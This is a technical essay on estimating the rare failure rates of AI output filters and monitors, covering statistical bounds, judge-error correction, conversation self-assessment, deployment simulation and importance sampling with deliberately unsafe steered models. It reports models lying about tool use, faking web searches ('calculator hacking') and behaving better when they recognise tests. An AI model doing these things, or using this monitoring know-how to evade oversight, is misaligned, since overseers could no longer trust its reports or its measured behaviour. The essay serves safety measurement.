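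*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses the continuous-time version of this result to argue that testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability. A common requirement for software such as aircraft controls was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Under a flat prior, a system that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

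A uniform prior is implausible for a working filter, because it gives the filter a 50% chance of failing on more than half of all queries. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their flat prior is unrealistic, so they also ask what an assessor would have to believe in advance for a short test to be enough. In their example, the assessor must give the system a 50% chance of running for a million hours after seeing it run for 1,000 hours without a failure. Almost all of that confidence came from the prior, since the assessor already put the chance at 45.8% before the test under one prior that meets this requirement, and at 49.9% under another.

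Littlewood and Strigini then examine where such a prior could come from. A good track record provides only limited confidence. If ten earlier products built by the same method all met their targets, and the assessor started with a uniform prior on the method's success rate, the chance that the next one will meet its target is 11/12, or about 92%. A product's own clean record is weaker evidence after a repair, because the repair may introduce a new fault. The same is true of a filter after retraining. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini expect the gain to be modest. One alternative is to design the wider system so that it doesn't depend on near-perfect software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands.

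### The same arithmetic for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The human rate in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

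That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths and gives only an upper bound. Estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety as measured by deaths, though a few million miles could be enough for more common events such as crashes.

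For a pipeline that fails once in a million queries, estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 96 million queries by the same formulas. Showing that a new filter fails 20% less often than a known rate of one in a million would take about 124 million, roughly 40 times the three million clean trials needed for an upper bound. If the old filter's rate were also uncertain, the comparison would take even more queries.

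Queries accumulate much faster than miles. A service with a billion queries a day receives three million in about four minutes. But a service with that much traffic is already open to the public, and someone still has to judge the answers.

### Bringing in other evidence

Anyone releasing a car or a filter knows more about it than how many trials it has survived. Zhao, Robu and colleagues based their reply to Kalra and Paddock on this point in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states one or two defensible beliefs instead of a complete prior, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal. The method then finds the prior that gives the least confidence after the test, among all priors consistent with those beliefs.

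Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and p the less demanding rate that the assessor wants to claim. For a clean test, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. The confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set a goal for self-driving cars of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident in advance that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million miles, more than the 275 million required by the standard calculation.

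For a pipeline with a goal of one failure in 100 million queries and a claim of one in a million, the formula requires about 755,000 clean trials for the confident assessor and 5.2 million for the doubtful one. The confident assessor needs only about a quarter of the usual three million because they were already 90% confident before the test. Reaching 95% means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them. A test of 5,000 clean queries would raise this assessor's confidence from 90% to 90.04%.

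With only these beliefs, no amount of failure-free testing supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal. Failures also increase the amount of testing the conservative method requires. In an example with 43 deaths, it required 79 billion miles, while the standard calculation required about five billion.

If trials may not be independent, a long run without failures can eventually reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, considered an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the trials are independent, every trial without a failure increases confidence in the claim. If the assessor suspects that the outcomes are positively correlated, confidence rises at first but eventually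 falls, even though no trial has failed. This happens because a system that fails once in 100,000 demands should eventually fail in a long enough test, whereas a test that is too easy, or whose judge cannot recognise failures, may never record one. A very long run without failures therefore starts to suggest that the test is bad. Planting known harmful answers in a filter's test and checking whether the judge flags them would help to resolve that doubt.

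A filter's operator should also log missed harmful answers and wrongly blocked harmless ones separately. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes, much as a filter allows or blocks an answer. If the assessor assumes only that the monitor's total error rate is above zero, a single error of known type, such as a missed danger, reduces the conservative confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. Under that assumption, a good monitor might make only the other type of error, in which case one missed danger would prove that the monitor is not good. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type, a finite number of error-free trials restores confidence. Records that give only the total number of errors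 hide this problem and can make the system look safer than it is.

### How far the reply reaches for a filter

Conservative Bayesian inference needs strong evidence from outside the test, and little is available for filters. A nuclear shutdown system may be simple enough for engineers to argue that it contains no faults. A self-driving car can have a simple backup system that stops it, and engineers can verify that system by conventional methods. An output filter is usually a trained model that nobody can verify this way, and a benchmark of a few thousand examples cannot justify 90% confidence in a rate of one in 100 million. Even for cars, Zhao and colleagues write that finding support for strong enough priors "remains an unsolved problem". The calculation also assumes that future queries come from the same population as the test. This assumption fails when attackers adapt, so researchers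 cannot simply count red-team results as more trials.

The method is more useful for modest claims about parts of the pipeline. If earlier tests justify 90% confidence that a filter misses at most one harmful answer in 10,000, then a new test in which it blocks all of about 830 harmful answers supports 95% confidence that it misses at most one in 1,000, whereas without the prior the test would need 3,000 harmful answers.

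Testing the parts separately can also require far fewer trials. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 3,700 queries drawn from the traffic, and the filter blocks all 3,700 harmful answers in a second test. The model's rate of harmful answers and the filter's miss rate are then each below one in 1,000 with 97.5% confidence. Their product, the residual failure rate, is below one in a million with at least 95% confidence, after 7,400 trials instead of three million.

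The saving depends on the structure described in the previous section. The harmful answers in the second test must resemble those the model would write in real traffic. Such answers are rare and therefore hard to collect, unless the developer uses a sampling method that makes them common. The filter must also check every answer. If 1% of queries bypass it, the bound rises from about 1 in a million to 11 in a million, and neither test would detect the bypass.

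## Measuring the rate in real conversations

Once a pipeline is running, its traffic is the natural place to measure the residual failure rate, because it is plentiful and comes from the population that matters. But someone has to find the failures among the answers that the filter released.

### Why blocked answers reveal nothing about misses

Blocked answers are the easiest to review, because there are few of them and the pipeline has already set them aside. Reading them shows how often the filter is right when it blocks, but not what share of harmful answers it misses. Suppose the filter blocks 10,000 answers in a day and reviewers judge 9,000 of them harmful. The miss rate is 0.1% if nine other harmful answers reached users and 50% if 9,000 did, and the blocked answers could be identical in both cases.

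User complaints don't reliably show how often filters fail. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. That share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, and some users don't report content they were looking for. Someone who asked a chatbot for dangerous instructions and got them probably wouldn't report it either.

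### Sampling released answers by score

Reviewers therefore have to read released answers, and the filter's scores can tell them where to look. The operator divides the released answers into bands by score, draws a random sample from each band, and scales up what the reviewers find:

estimated misses = N₁ × k₁/n₁ + N₂ × k₂/n₂ + …

For each band, N is the number of released answers, n the number reviewed and k the number of those that were harmful.

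Suppose a service releases a billion answers in a day. A million of them score just below the threshold, and 1 in 1,000 of these is harmful, which makes 1,000 misses. The other 999 million have low scores, and 1 in 10 million of these is harmful, which adds about 100 misses. Reviewers read 5,000 answers from each group.

Reviewers can expect to find about five harmful answers near the threshold, which gives an estimate of 1,000 misses there, with a 95% interval from roughly 300 to 2,300. They will almost certainly find none among the low-score answers. By the rule of three, up to six in 10,000 of those 999 million answers could still be harmful, or about 600,000 misses. The true total is 1,100, but the reviewers cannot rule out a total more than 500 times as high.

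Sampling by score is a good way to find failures but a poor way to rule them out. A plain random sample of 10,000 released answers would probably contain no failures, but its upper bound would be 300,000, half that of the stratified review. The bound would be lower because it depends on how many low-score answers the reviewers read, and almost all the answers in a random sample would be low-score ones.

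The estimate would also be unreliable on any single day. Each low-score answer in the sample stands for about 200,000 others, so a single harmful one would add 200,000 to the estimated total. With daily reviews, a harmful low-score answer would turn up in the sample about once every five and a half years. The estimates would be right when averaged over many years, but the low-score estimate would be zero on nearly every day and about 2,000 times too high on the rare day when a harmful answer was sampled.

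Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the total for a given number of reviews. It makes the number of reviews in each band proportional to N × √(p × (1 − p)), where N is the number of answers in the band and p is the share that are harmful. Here it assigns about 91% of the reviews to the low-score band, although that band contains only 9% of the misses. A standard error of 20% of the total would then require about 2.5 million reviews, compared with 23 million for a plain random sample. That is still too many for a team of human reviewers to read to measure one day's traffic.

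Skipping the low-score band would make the work manageable, but it would leave out the failures the work is meant to measure. The filter gives low scores to any style of harmful answer it doesn't detect, so those answers all fall in that band. A classifier built by a different method can help by flagging the more suspicious answers there.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest replaces the bands with a continuous scale. Each piece of content gets a sampling weight

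w = Cᵛ × (sᵞ + ε)

where C is the number of times people saw it that day and s is a risk score from the site's safety models. The exponents ν and γ, both 1 in production, control how strongly views and risk affect the sample. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to its weight, and the estimate divides each sampled item's contribution by that chance, which cancels the deliberate oversampling of risky items. The small constant ε ensures that even an item with a score near zero can enter the sample.

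The score does not determine whether an item counts as a violation, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the safety models get worse, though the sample then contains fewer violations and the confidence interval widens. Raising γ brings more violations into the sample but makes the weights more uneven, so a few unlikely draws can dominate the result. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, this trade-off was manageable for γ between about 0.5 and 2 and worsened sharply above that. Pinterest tracks the problem with an effective sample size, (Σa)² ÷ Σa², where a is an item's views divided by its chance of being drawn. For 10,000 items, this is 10,000 if all values of a are equal and close to 1 if one value is many times larger than the sum of the others.

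A language model labels the sampled items about 15 times faster than human reviewers and at less than a tenth of the cost. The system has produced daily estimates for more than a year.

Operators can't sample conversations they don't keep. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the AI company does not store their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores such data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls and still allows checks for misuse. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without retention. Anthropic notes that some misuse involves stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. The estimate needs a separate line for unretained conversations, as it does for traffic the filter never saw.

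### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Once a language model labels the sample, its errors enter the estimate. Let θ be the true share of harmful answers, r the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it flags) and f its false positive rate. The judge then flags a share

p = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

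θ = (p − f) ÷ (r − f)

The operator estimates r and f on a calibration set of answers that both humans and the judge have labelled. The formula requires the judge to flag harmful answers more often than harmless ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition for failure rates in particular.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for benchmarks, where it works well. Its example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The judge's raw scores overstate a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understate it above that. With a raw score of 30%, about 200 human labels are enough to narrow the 95% interval for the corrected accuracy to 10 percentage points.

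Rare failures are harder to measure because the judge's false positives can outnumber them, as the first section showed. Missed failures distort the estimate much less, because a judge that misses 10% of harmful answers lowers it by 10% however rare those answers are.

Now suppose that one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and that the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.11% of harmless ones. The judge then flags 0.1109% of all answers, which is 111 times the true failure rate. The correction removes this overestimate only if the operator knows the false positive rate almost exactly.

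| False positive rate the operator assumes | Corrected estimate, per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|
| 0.100% | 12.1 |
| 0.109% | 2.1 |
| 0.110% (the actual rate) | 1.0 |
| 0.111% | −0.1 |
| 0.120% | −10.1 |

An operator who believes the rate is 0.10% overestimates failures twelvefold, while an equal error in the other direction produces a negative estimate.

Estimating the false positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, the size of those two errors, would require humans to label about 420,000 harmless answers. Calibration sets are usually far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether the two comments in a pair are similar. The calibration set had 164 pairs, and GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so its false positive rate could be anywhere from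 about 0.7% to 9%. That range is tolerable if similar comments are common, but it is too wide to be useful for measuring anything that happens once in 100,000 cases.

Humans could estimate a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 20% by labeling 2.5 million answers themselves, without a judge. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues give implies that reaching the same precision with the corrected judge would take about 340 million human-labeled harmless answers just for calibration.

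### Reusing a calibration, and prediction-powered inference

A judge's accuracy can depend on which model's answers it reads, so a calibration done for one model can mislead when developers reuse it for later models to save effort. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) summarises accuracy by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus false positive rate (r − f) and equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. In one comparison of two models, a shared calibration made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence.

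Fiedler advises checking that J is large and that it is similar for the models under comparison. Those checks aren't enough for rare failures. Suppose an operator measures a false positive rate of 0.10% on one model's answers, and the next model writes more about medicine, which raises the rate to 0.11%. J is about 0.9 for both models, but if the operator corrects both results using 0.10%, the estimated failure rate rises twelvefold even though the true rate hasn't changed.

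Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the human-labelled sample)

If the judge flags a larger share of the human-labelled answers than of the large sample, the human-labelled sample probably contains too many harmful answers by chance, so the formula slightly lowers the rate estimated from the human labels. The judge's systematic errors appear in both of its rates and cancel. The factor λ controls the size of the adjustment, and a variant called PPI++ sets it to make the estimate as precise as possible. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ degraded much less than a shared Rogan-Gladen correction as the judge's accuracy on the two models diverged.

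Lee and colleagues prefer the older Rogan-Gladen correction for a different reason. Prediction-powered inference can be biased if the human-labelled answers come from a different population than the rest. The Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased in that case as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is truly harmful, though Fiedler's biology results suggest that this condition can fail badly. An operator can avoid having to choose between the methods on these grounds by drawing the human-labelled sample at random from the traffic being measured, as Pinterest does.

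Neither method overcomes the rarity of harmful answers. In the example with one harmful answer in 100,000, prediction-powered inference with the best λ and unlimited judge labels would reduce the variance by only 0.7% compared with human labels alone. More than 99% of the judge's flags are false, so the number of flags carries almost no information about the number of harmful answers.

The judge is far more useful for deciding what humans should read. Out of a million answers in the example, it flags about 1,109, including nine of the ten harmful ones. Humans can read all 1,109 in a few days, find the nine, and divide by the judge's sensitivity of 90% to get ten. The false positive rate no longer enters the calculation. Dobi and colleagues describe a similar routine for sudden rises in Pinterest's figures, treating each rise as suspect until the judge has labelled the same items again and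 experts have checked the flagged items with the most influence on the estimate.

The remaining source of error is the judge's sensitivity. An error in this figure has a limited effect, since if the judge catches 45% of harmful answers instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate will be half the true rate. But the harmful answers in this sample have already got past one classifier, and a judge with similar blind spots will miss more of them than it did in its calibration set. The only direct check is to have humans read a random sample of unflagged answers, and the upper bound from that check is as loose as the one for the low-score band.

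### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has screened conversations since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system appends a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude answers in a fixed format that covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a human should review it, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation.

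This takes little extra computation because the computer has already processed the conversation and still holds the intermediate results in memory. A separate classifier would have to read everything again. The added computation is under 2%, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some separate classifiers use nearly a quarter as much computing power as the service itself. Users don't see the assessment, and it does not become part of the conversation.

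On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier rated high priority, at a false positive rate of 1%. 凤凰网 reports that the share rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest.

These percentages measure agreement with another classifier. The true recall (the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment flags) could be quite different. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment flags 78% of those, which is 62% of all harmful conversations. Self-assessment might flag anywhere from none to all of the 20% that the stronger classifier misses, so its recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

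The lower end is more plausible. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained the model on assessments written by Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, so the trained model never learned to flag harm that Mythos Preview overlooks. A stronger classifier based on a similar model would overlook much of that harm too, and the agreement figure would not drop. More encouragingly, when Anthropic left all examples of fraud out of the training data, the model still flagged more than 80% of fraud cases in tests.

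The stronger classifier also produces false positives, and matching them counts as success. For example, if it flagged 80 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, another classifier could match 78% of those flags, or about 842, without catching any of the harmful conversations. As with Anthropic's scan of its contractor platforms, measuring true recall would require conversations already known to be harmful, including some that the stronger classifier missed.

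Self-assessment is better for finding misuse than for measuring its rate. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a 78% recall and a 1% false positive rate produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false ones per million conversations. Many flags on one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag, so Anthropic groups flags by organisation every night and passes accounts with several serious flags in a day to its safety team, 凤凰网 reports. One such search found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the American clearing house for such cases. Zhang and colleagues write that self-assessment revealed some large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

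Flags also can't be counted as residual failures, because a flag marks a potentially harmful request, which Claude may have refused. The record of refusals helps to exclude those cases, but someone would still have to judge whether the remaining answers were harmful.

Anthropic had earlier given up much of this kind of work, at least for chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it said it was using offline monitoring, in which classifiers read conversations after the fact, to find jailbreaks in use or measure how often people discovered new ones. Such classifiers can be more accurate than live ones because no user is waiting for them. By February 2026 Anthropic had given offline monitoring less emphasis, saying "we haven't found it to be actionable enough to prioritize." Self-assessment, which was running four months later, covers many more kinds of harm, and a flag for fraud or abuse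 leads to an obvious action, such as closing an account. Its lower cost may also have mattered. A company that judges a monitoring programme by how many cases it can act on may stop funding the programme even when it is the only source of a miss rate.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Monitoring measures failures after users have seen them. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which produced the harassment figure in the first section, is meant to forecast them before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes its five steps.

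1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour it does track, OpenAI fixes a grader (a language model with set instructions) and has it label the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
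5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users, but messages written by real users give it little sign that it is being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the samples from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

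The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 categories. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were forms of model misconduct, such as inventing facts or lying about tool use.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI first tested whether the simulation could predict which problems would become more or less common. It compared the simulation with the selected hard cases mentioned earlier, which it calls "Challenging Prompts". Nine categories of harmful content could be compared across three releases, and in 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts.

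There are only thirteen cases, and part of the gap comes from how the extremism cases were scored. They account for three of the six errors by the challenging prompts. No model failed on any extremism prompt, so the prompts predicted no change each time, which was scored as wrong. Without those three cases, the challenging prompts were right in 7 of 10. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

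The second test compared 60 forecast rates with the actual rates and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But almost any sensible forecast will correlate well, because some misbehaviours are more than 100 times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

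OpenAI's test led to the same conclusion. Before looking at the real GPT-5.4 data, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming unchanged rates. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not overall (p = 0.657). The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast. When little has changed, the simulation's errors are larger than the change itself.

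The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the prediction would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. This kept the users and the model the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, which caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects that the software producing the simulated replies differed from the live system, and has since fixed this. Tool use remains harder to simulate realistically, because a tool's response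 depends on files and websites that may have changed. In tests on OpenAI's internal coding traffic, another model made up the tools' responses. When that model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and other aids, a GPT-5.4 detector could barely tell the results from real ones.

### What the simulation measures

The forecasts describe how a model behaves with ordinary users of ChatGPT. OpenAI left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, traffic from other companies' software, and users who had not allowed their data to be used to improve models. Someone planning serious harm has good reason to choose several of these options. Each replay also stops after one reply, so it doesn't capture what happens when a user rephrases a refused request. Longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but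 those experiments used ordinary traffic, in which few people are trying to get around a refusal.

To forecast a pipeline's residual failure rate, a developer would also have to run the filter on the simulated replies and count only the harmful ones it released, which leaves even fewer cases. The developer can still use the simulation to estimate how often the model writes harmful answers before filtering, which is one of the quantities the calculation needs.

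Comparing the forecast with real traffic can miss grader errors, because the same graders label the replies before and after release. A grader that wrongly flags five harmless replies in 100,000 will do so both times, so the forecast and the measured rate can agree closely while both are far from the true rate. GPT-5.4's measured rate for extremism was 4.6 per 100,000, so an error of that size could account for every case.

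OpenAI calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour must be for the audit to find it. It assumed that the audit notices any kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. For a 95% chance of catching them all, each must be common enough to have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. That requires an expected count of about 20. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, the smallest detectable rate is 20 ÷ 700,000, or 0.00286%, about one reply in 35,000. At a rate just below that limit, a service with a billion replies a day could produce more than 28,000 failures daily. Little evidence supports the assumption that the audit notices everything that occurs at least ten times. The audit's only known success is finding calculator hacking, which was fairly common and which the researchers found in retrospect.

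For known kinds of misbehaviour, a grader can count single cases, so the limit is lower, but a small count gives an imprecise rate. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI's researchers propose that future versions oversample conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

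## Importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe model

Testers can also oversample likely failures, and then correct for it, among the answers to a single query. A tester alters a copy of the model so that it often complies with harmful requests, collects its harmful answers, and weights each one according to how likely the original model was to write it. In this method, called importance sampling, the original is the target model and the altered copy is the proposal model.

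Importance sampling is useful here because sampling the target model directly takes too many answers when harmful ones are rare. If a fraction p of the model's answers to a query are harmful, N answers give an estimate with a relative standard error of about 1/√(Np). *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) points out that an error of 10% therefore requires about 100/p answers. If the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, a single query requires about a million answers.

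### The identity and the estimator

Let t(y) be the probability that the target model gives the answer y, and u(y) the probability that the unsafe proposal gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge counts y as harmful and 0 if not. Summing over all possible answers,

p = Σ t(y) × h(y) = Σ u(y) × [t(y) ÷ u(y)] × h(y)

The second sum only multiplies and divides by u(y), but it is now an average over answers that the proposal writes. The ratio w(y) = t(y) ÷ u(y) is the importance weight. The tester draws N answers from the proposal and computes

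estimate = [w(y₁) × h(y₁) + … + w(y_N) × h(y_N)] ÷ N

The expected value of each term is the second sum, which equals p. The average of N terms therefore also has expected value p, so the estimate is unbiased for any N.

The only condition is that the proposal must be able to write every harmful answer the target can. If u(y) is zero for some of them, the second sum leaves them out, and the estimate is too low however many answers the tester draws. Angell and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the proposal must be able to write anything the target can. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so the condition is easy to meet in theory, but a tester can break it by using a common setting that discards unlikely tokens before sampling.

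Unbiased estimates are right on average over many tests, but they can be useless in practice because almost every single test is far off. Suppose the target has just two harmful answers to some query, A with a probability of 2 in 100,000 and B with 8 in 100,000, so p is one in 10,000. The proposal produces A almost half the time and B once in 10,000 times. The weight is then 0.00004 for A and 0.8 for B. In 97% of tests with 300 samples, B never appears and the estimate is about five times too low. In nearly all the others, B appears once and the estimate is about 27 times too high.

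### Why weights must be even

The ideal proposal writes only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target:

u*(y) = t(y) × h(y) ÷ p

Every weight then equals p, and a single sample gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p, but it shows that a good proposal should produce harmful answers often and make all of them more likely by a similar factor.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into parts that correspond to these two aims. Let r be the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful, and c the standard deviation of the weights among those harmful answers, divided by their mean. Then

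(relative standard error)² = [(1 − r) + c²] ÷ (r × N)

If the proposal is harmful half the time and the weights have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the right-hand side is (0.5 + 1) ÷ (0.5N), or 3/N. A relative error of 10% then requires 300 samples, while plain sampling requires about 3,300 times as many. The proposal in the two-answer example is also harmful half the time, but its weights are so uneven that it would need about 640,000 samples for the same error.

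A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which Pinterest uses for its daily sample. Owen gives the example of estimating the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. Quadrupling the average length of every task made long projects common, but 10,000 samples had an effective size of only 4.9, and one sample carried 43% of the total weight. Quadrupling only the four tasks on the critical path, those whose delay holds up the whole project, gave an effective size of about 7,470 from 200,000 samples and a standard error of about 1% of the estimate. Changing the other six tasks had been unnecessary, and each change made the weights more uneven.

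Language models are especially prone to this, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If every token's ratio is 5% higher in one 200-token answer than in another, the first answer's weight is about 17,000 times as large.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[u*(y) ÷ u(y)] over the target's harmful answers. For plain sampling, exp(D) is 1/p, or 10,000 in the running example. Suppose a proposal is harmful half the time, but its harmful answers diverge from the target's by an average of 0.05 per token. For 200-token answers, exp(D) is then about 44,000, so this proposal needs more samples than plain sampling. Estimates only start to be usable at these sample sizes, and a 10% error takes many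 more samples.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition. The number of samples must be large compared with w(y) ÷ p for nearly all the harmful answers the target would write. In the two-answer example, 80% of those answers are B, for which the ratio is 8,000, so 300 samples are far too few.

A tester cannot check this from the samples alone. When B does not appear, every observed harmful answer has the same weight, so the effective sample size looks perfect. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights cannot prove that a proposal covers unseen failures.

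Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, so it can be used when the probabilities are known only up to a constant. A tester with access to a language model's token probabilities doesn't need this method and is better off without it, because its proposal has to cover harmless answers as well as harmful ones. By a bound that Owen gives, even the best possible proposal with self-normalisation would need about 400 samples for a 10% error.

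### How Angell and colleagues build the proposal

Angell and colleagues make their unsafe models by activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations while it generates text and needs no retraining. The steering strength is adjustable, which matters for the estimator because stronger steering yields more harmful answers but makes them less like the ones the target model would write. Two further adjustments bring the proposal back towards the target.

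The first is mixing, which makes each token's probability a blend of the two models' probabilities, with a share α from the target. This guarantees the support condition and keeps any single token's ratio from exceeding 1/α. But the ratios multiply across tokens, so mixing puts no useful limit on the weight of a long answer. Owen describes a more protective variant, the defensive mixture, in which the tester chooses one of the two models at random for the whole answer. If the tester chooses the target a tenth of the time, no answer can have a weight above ten, and in the worst case the tester needs about ten times as many samples as with plain sampling.

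The second adjustment is to have the unsafe model write only the first few tokens and the target model write the rest. After the switch, the ratio for every token is 1, so only the opening tokens affect the weight. With a 5% difference per token, 20 tokens change the weight by a factor of about 2.7 instead of 17,000. This works well if the opening largely determines whether the model complies.

The tester must then choose a steering strength, a mixing share and a switching point. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to search for the settings that minimise D. Beh and colleagues proved that the share of a proposal's answers that are harmful is never below exp(−D), so a small D also guarantees a reasonable supply of harmful answers. The search has three steps.

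1. Draw answers from many proposals with randomly chosen settings, and have the judge grade them.
2. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the random mixture of proposals. The weighted answers stand in for a sample of the target's own harmful answers.
3. For every combination of settings on a grid, compute how probable those weighted answers would be, and keep the combination with the highest average log probability.

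The third step only rescores existing answers, so trying another combination requires no new sampling. Angell and colleagues ran the search on 10% of their requests and used the selected proposal for all requests. On all five models, this proposal had a lower error than proposals with other steering strengths.

The cross-entropy method can focus on one kind of failure and ignore another. Owen demonstrates this with an event that can happen in two equally likely ways. The method moved towards one of them and underestimated the event's probability by about half. A mixture with one component for each known kind of failure avoids this, but it can still miss unknown kinds.

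### How accurate the estimates were

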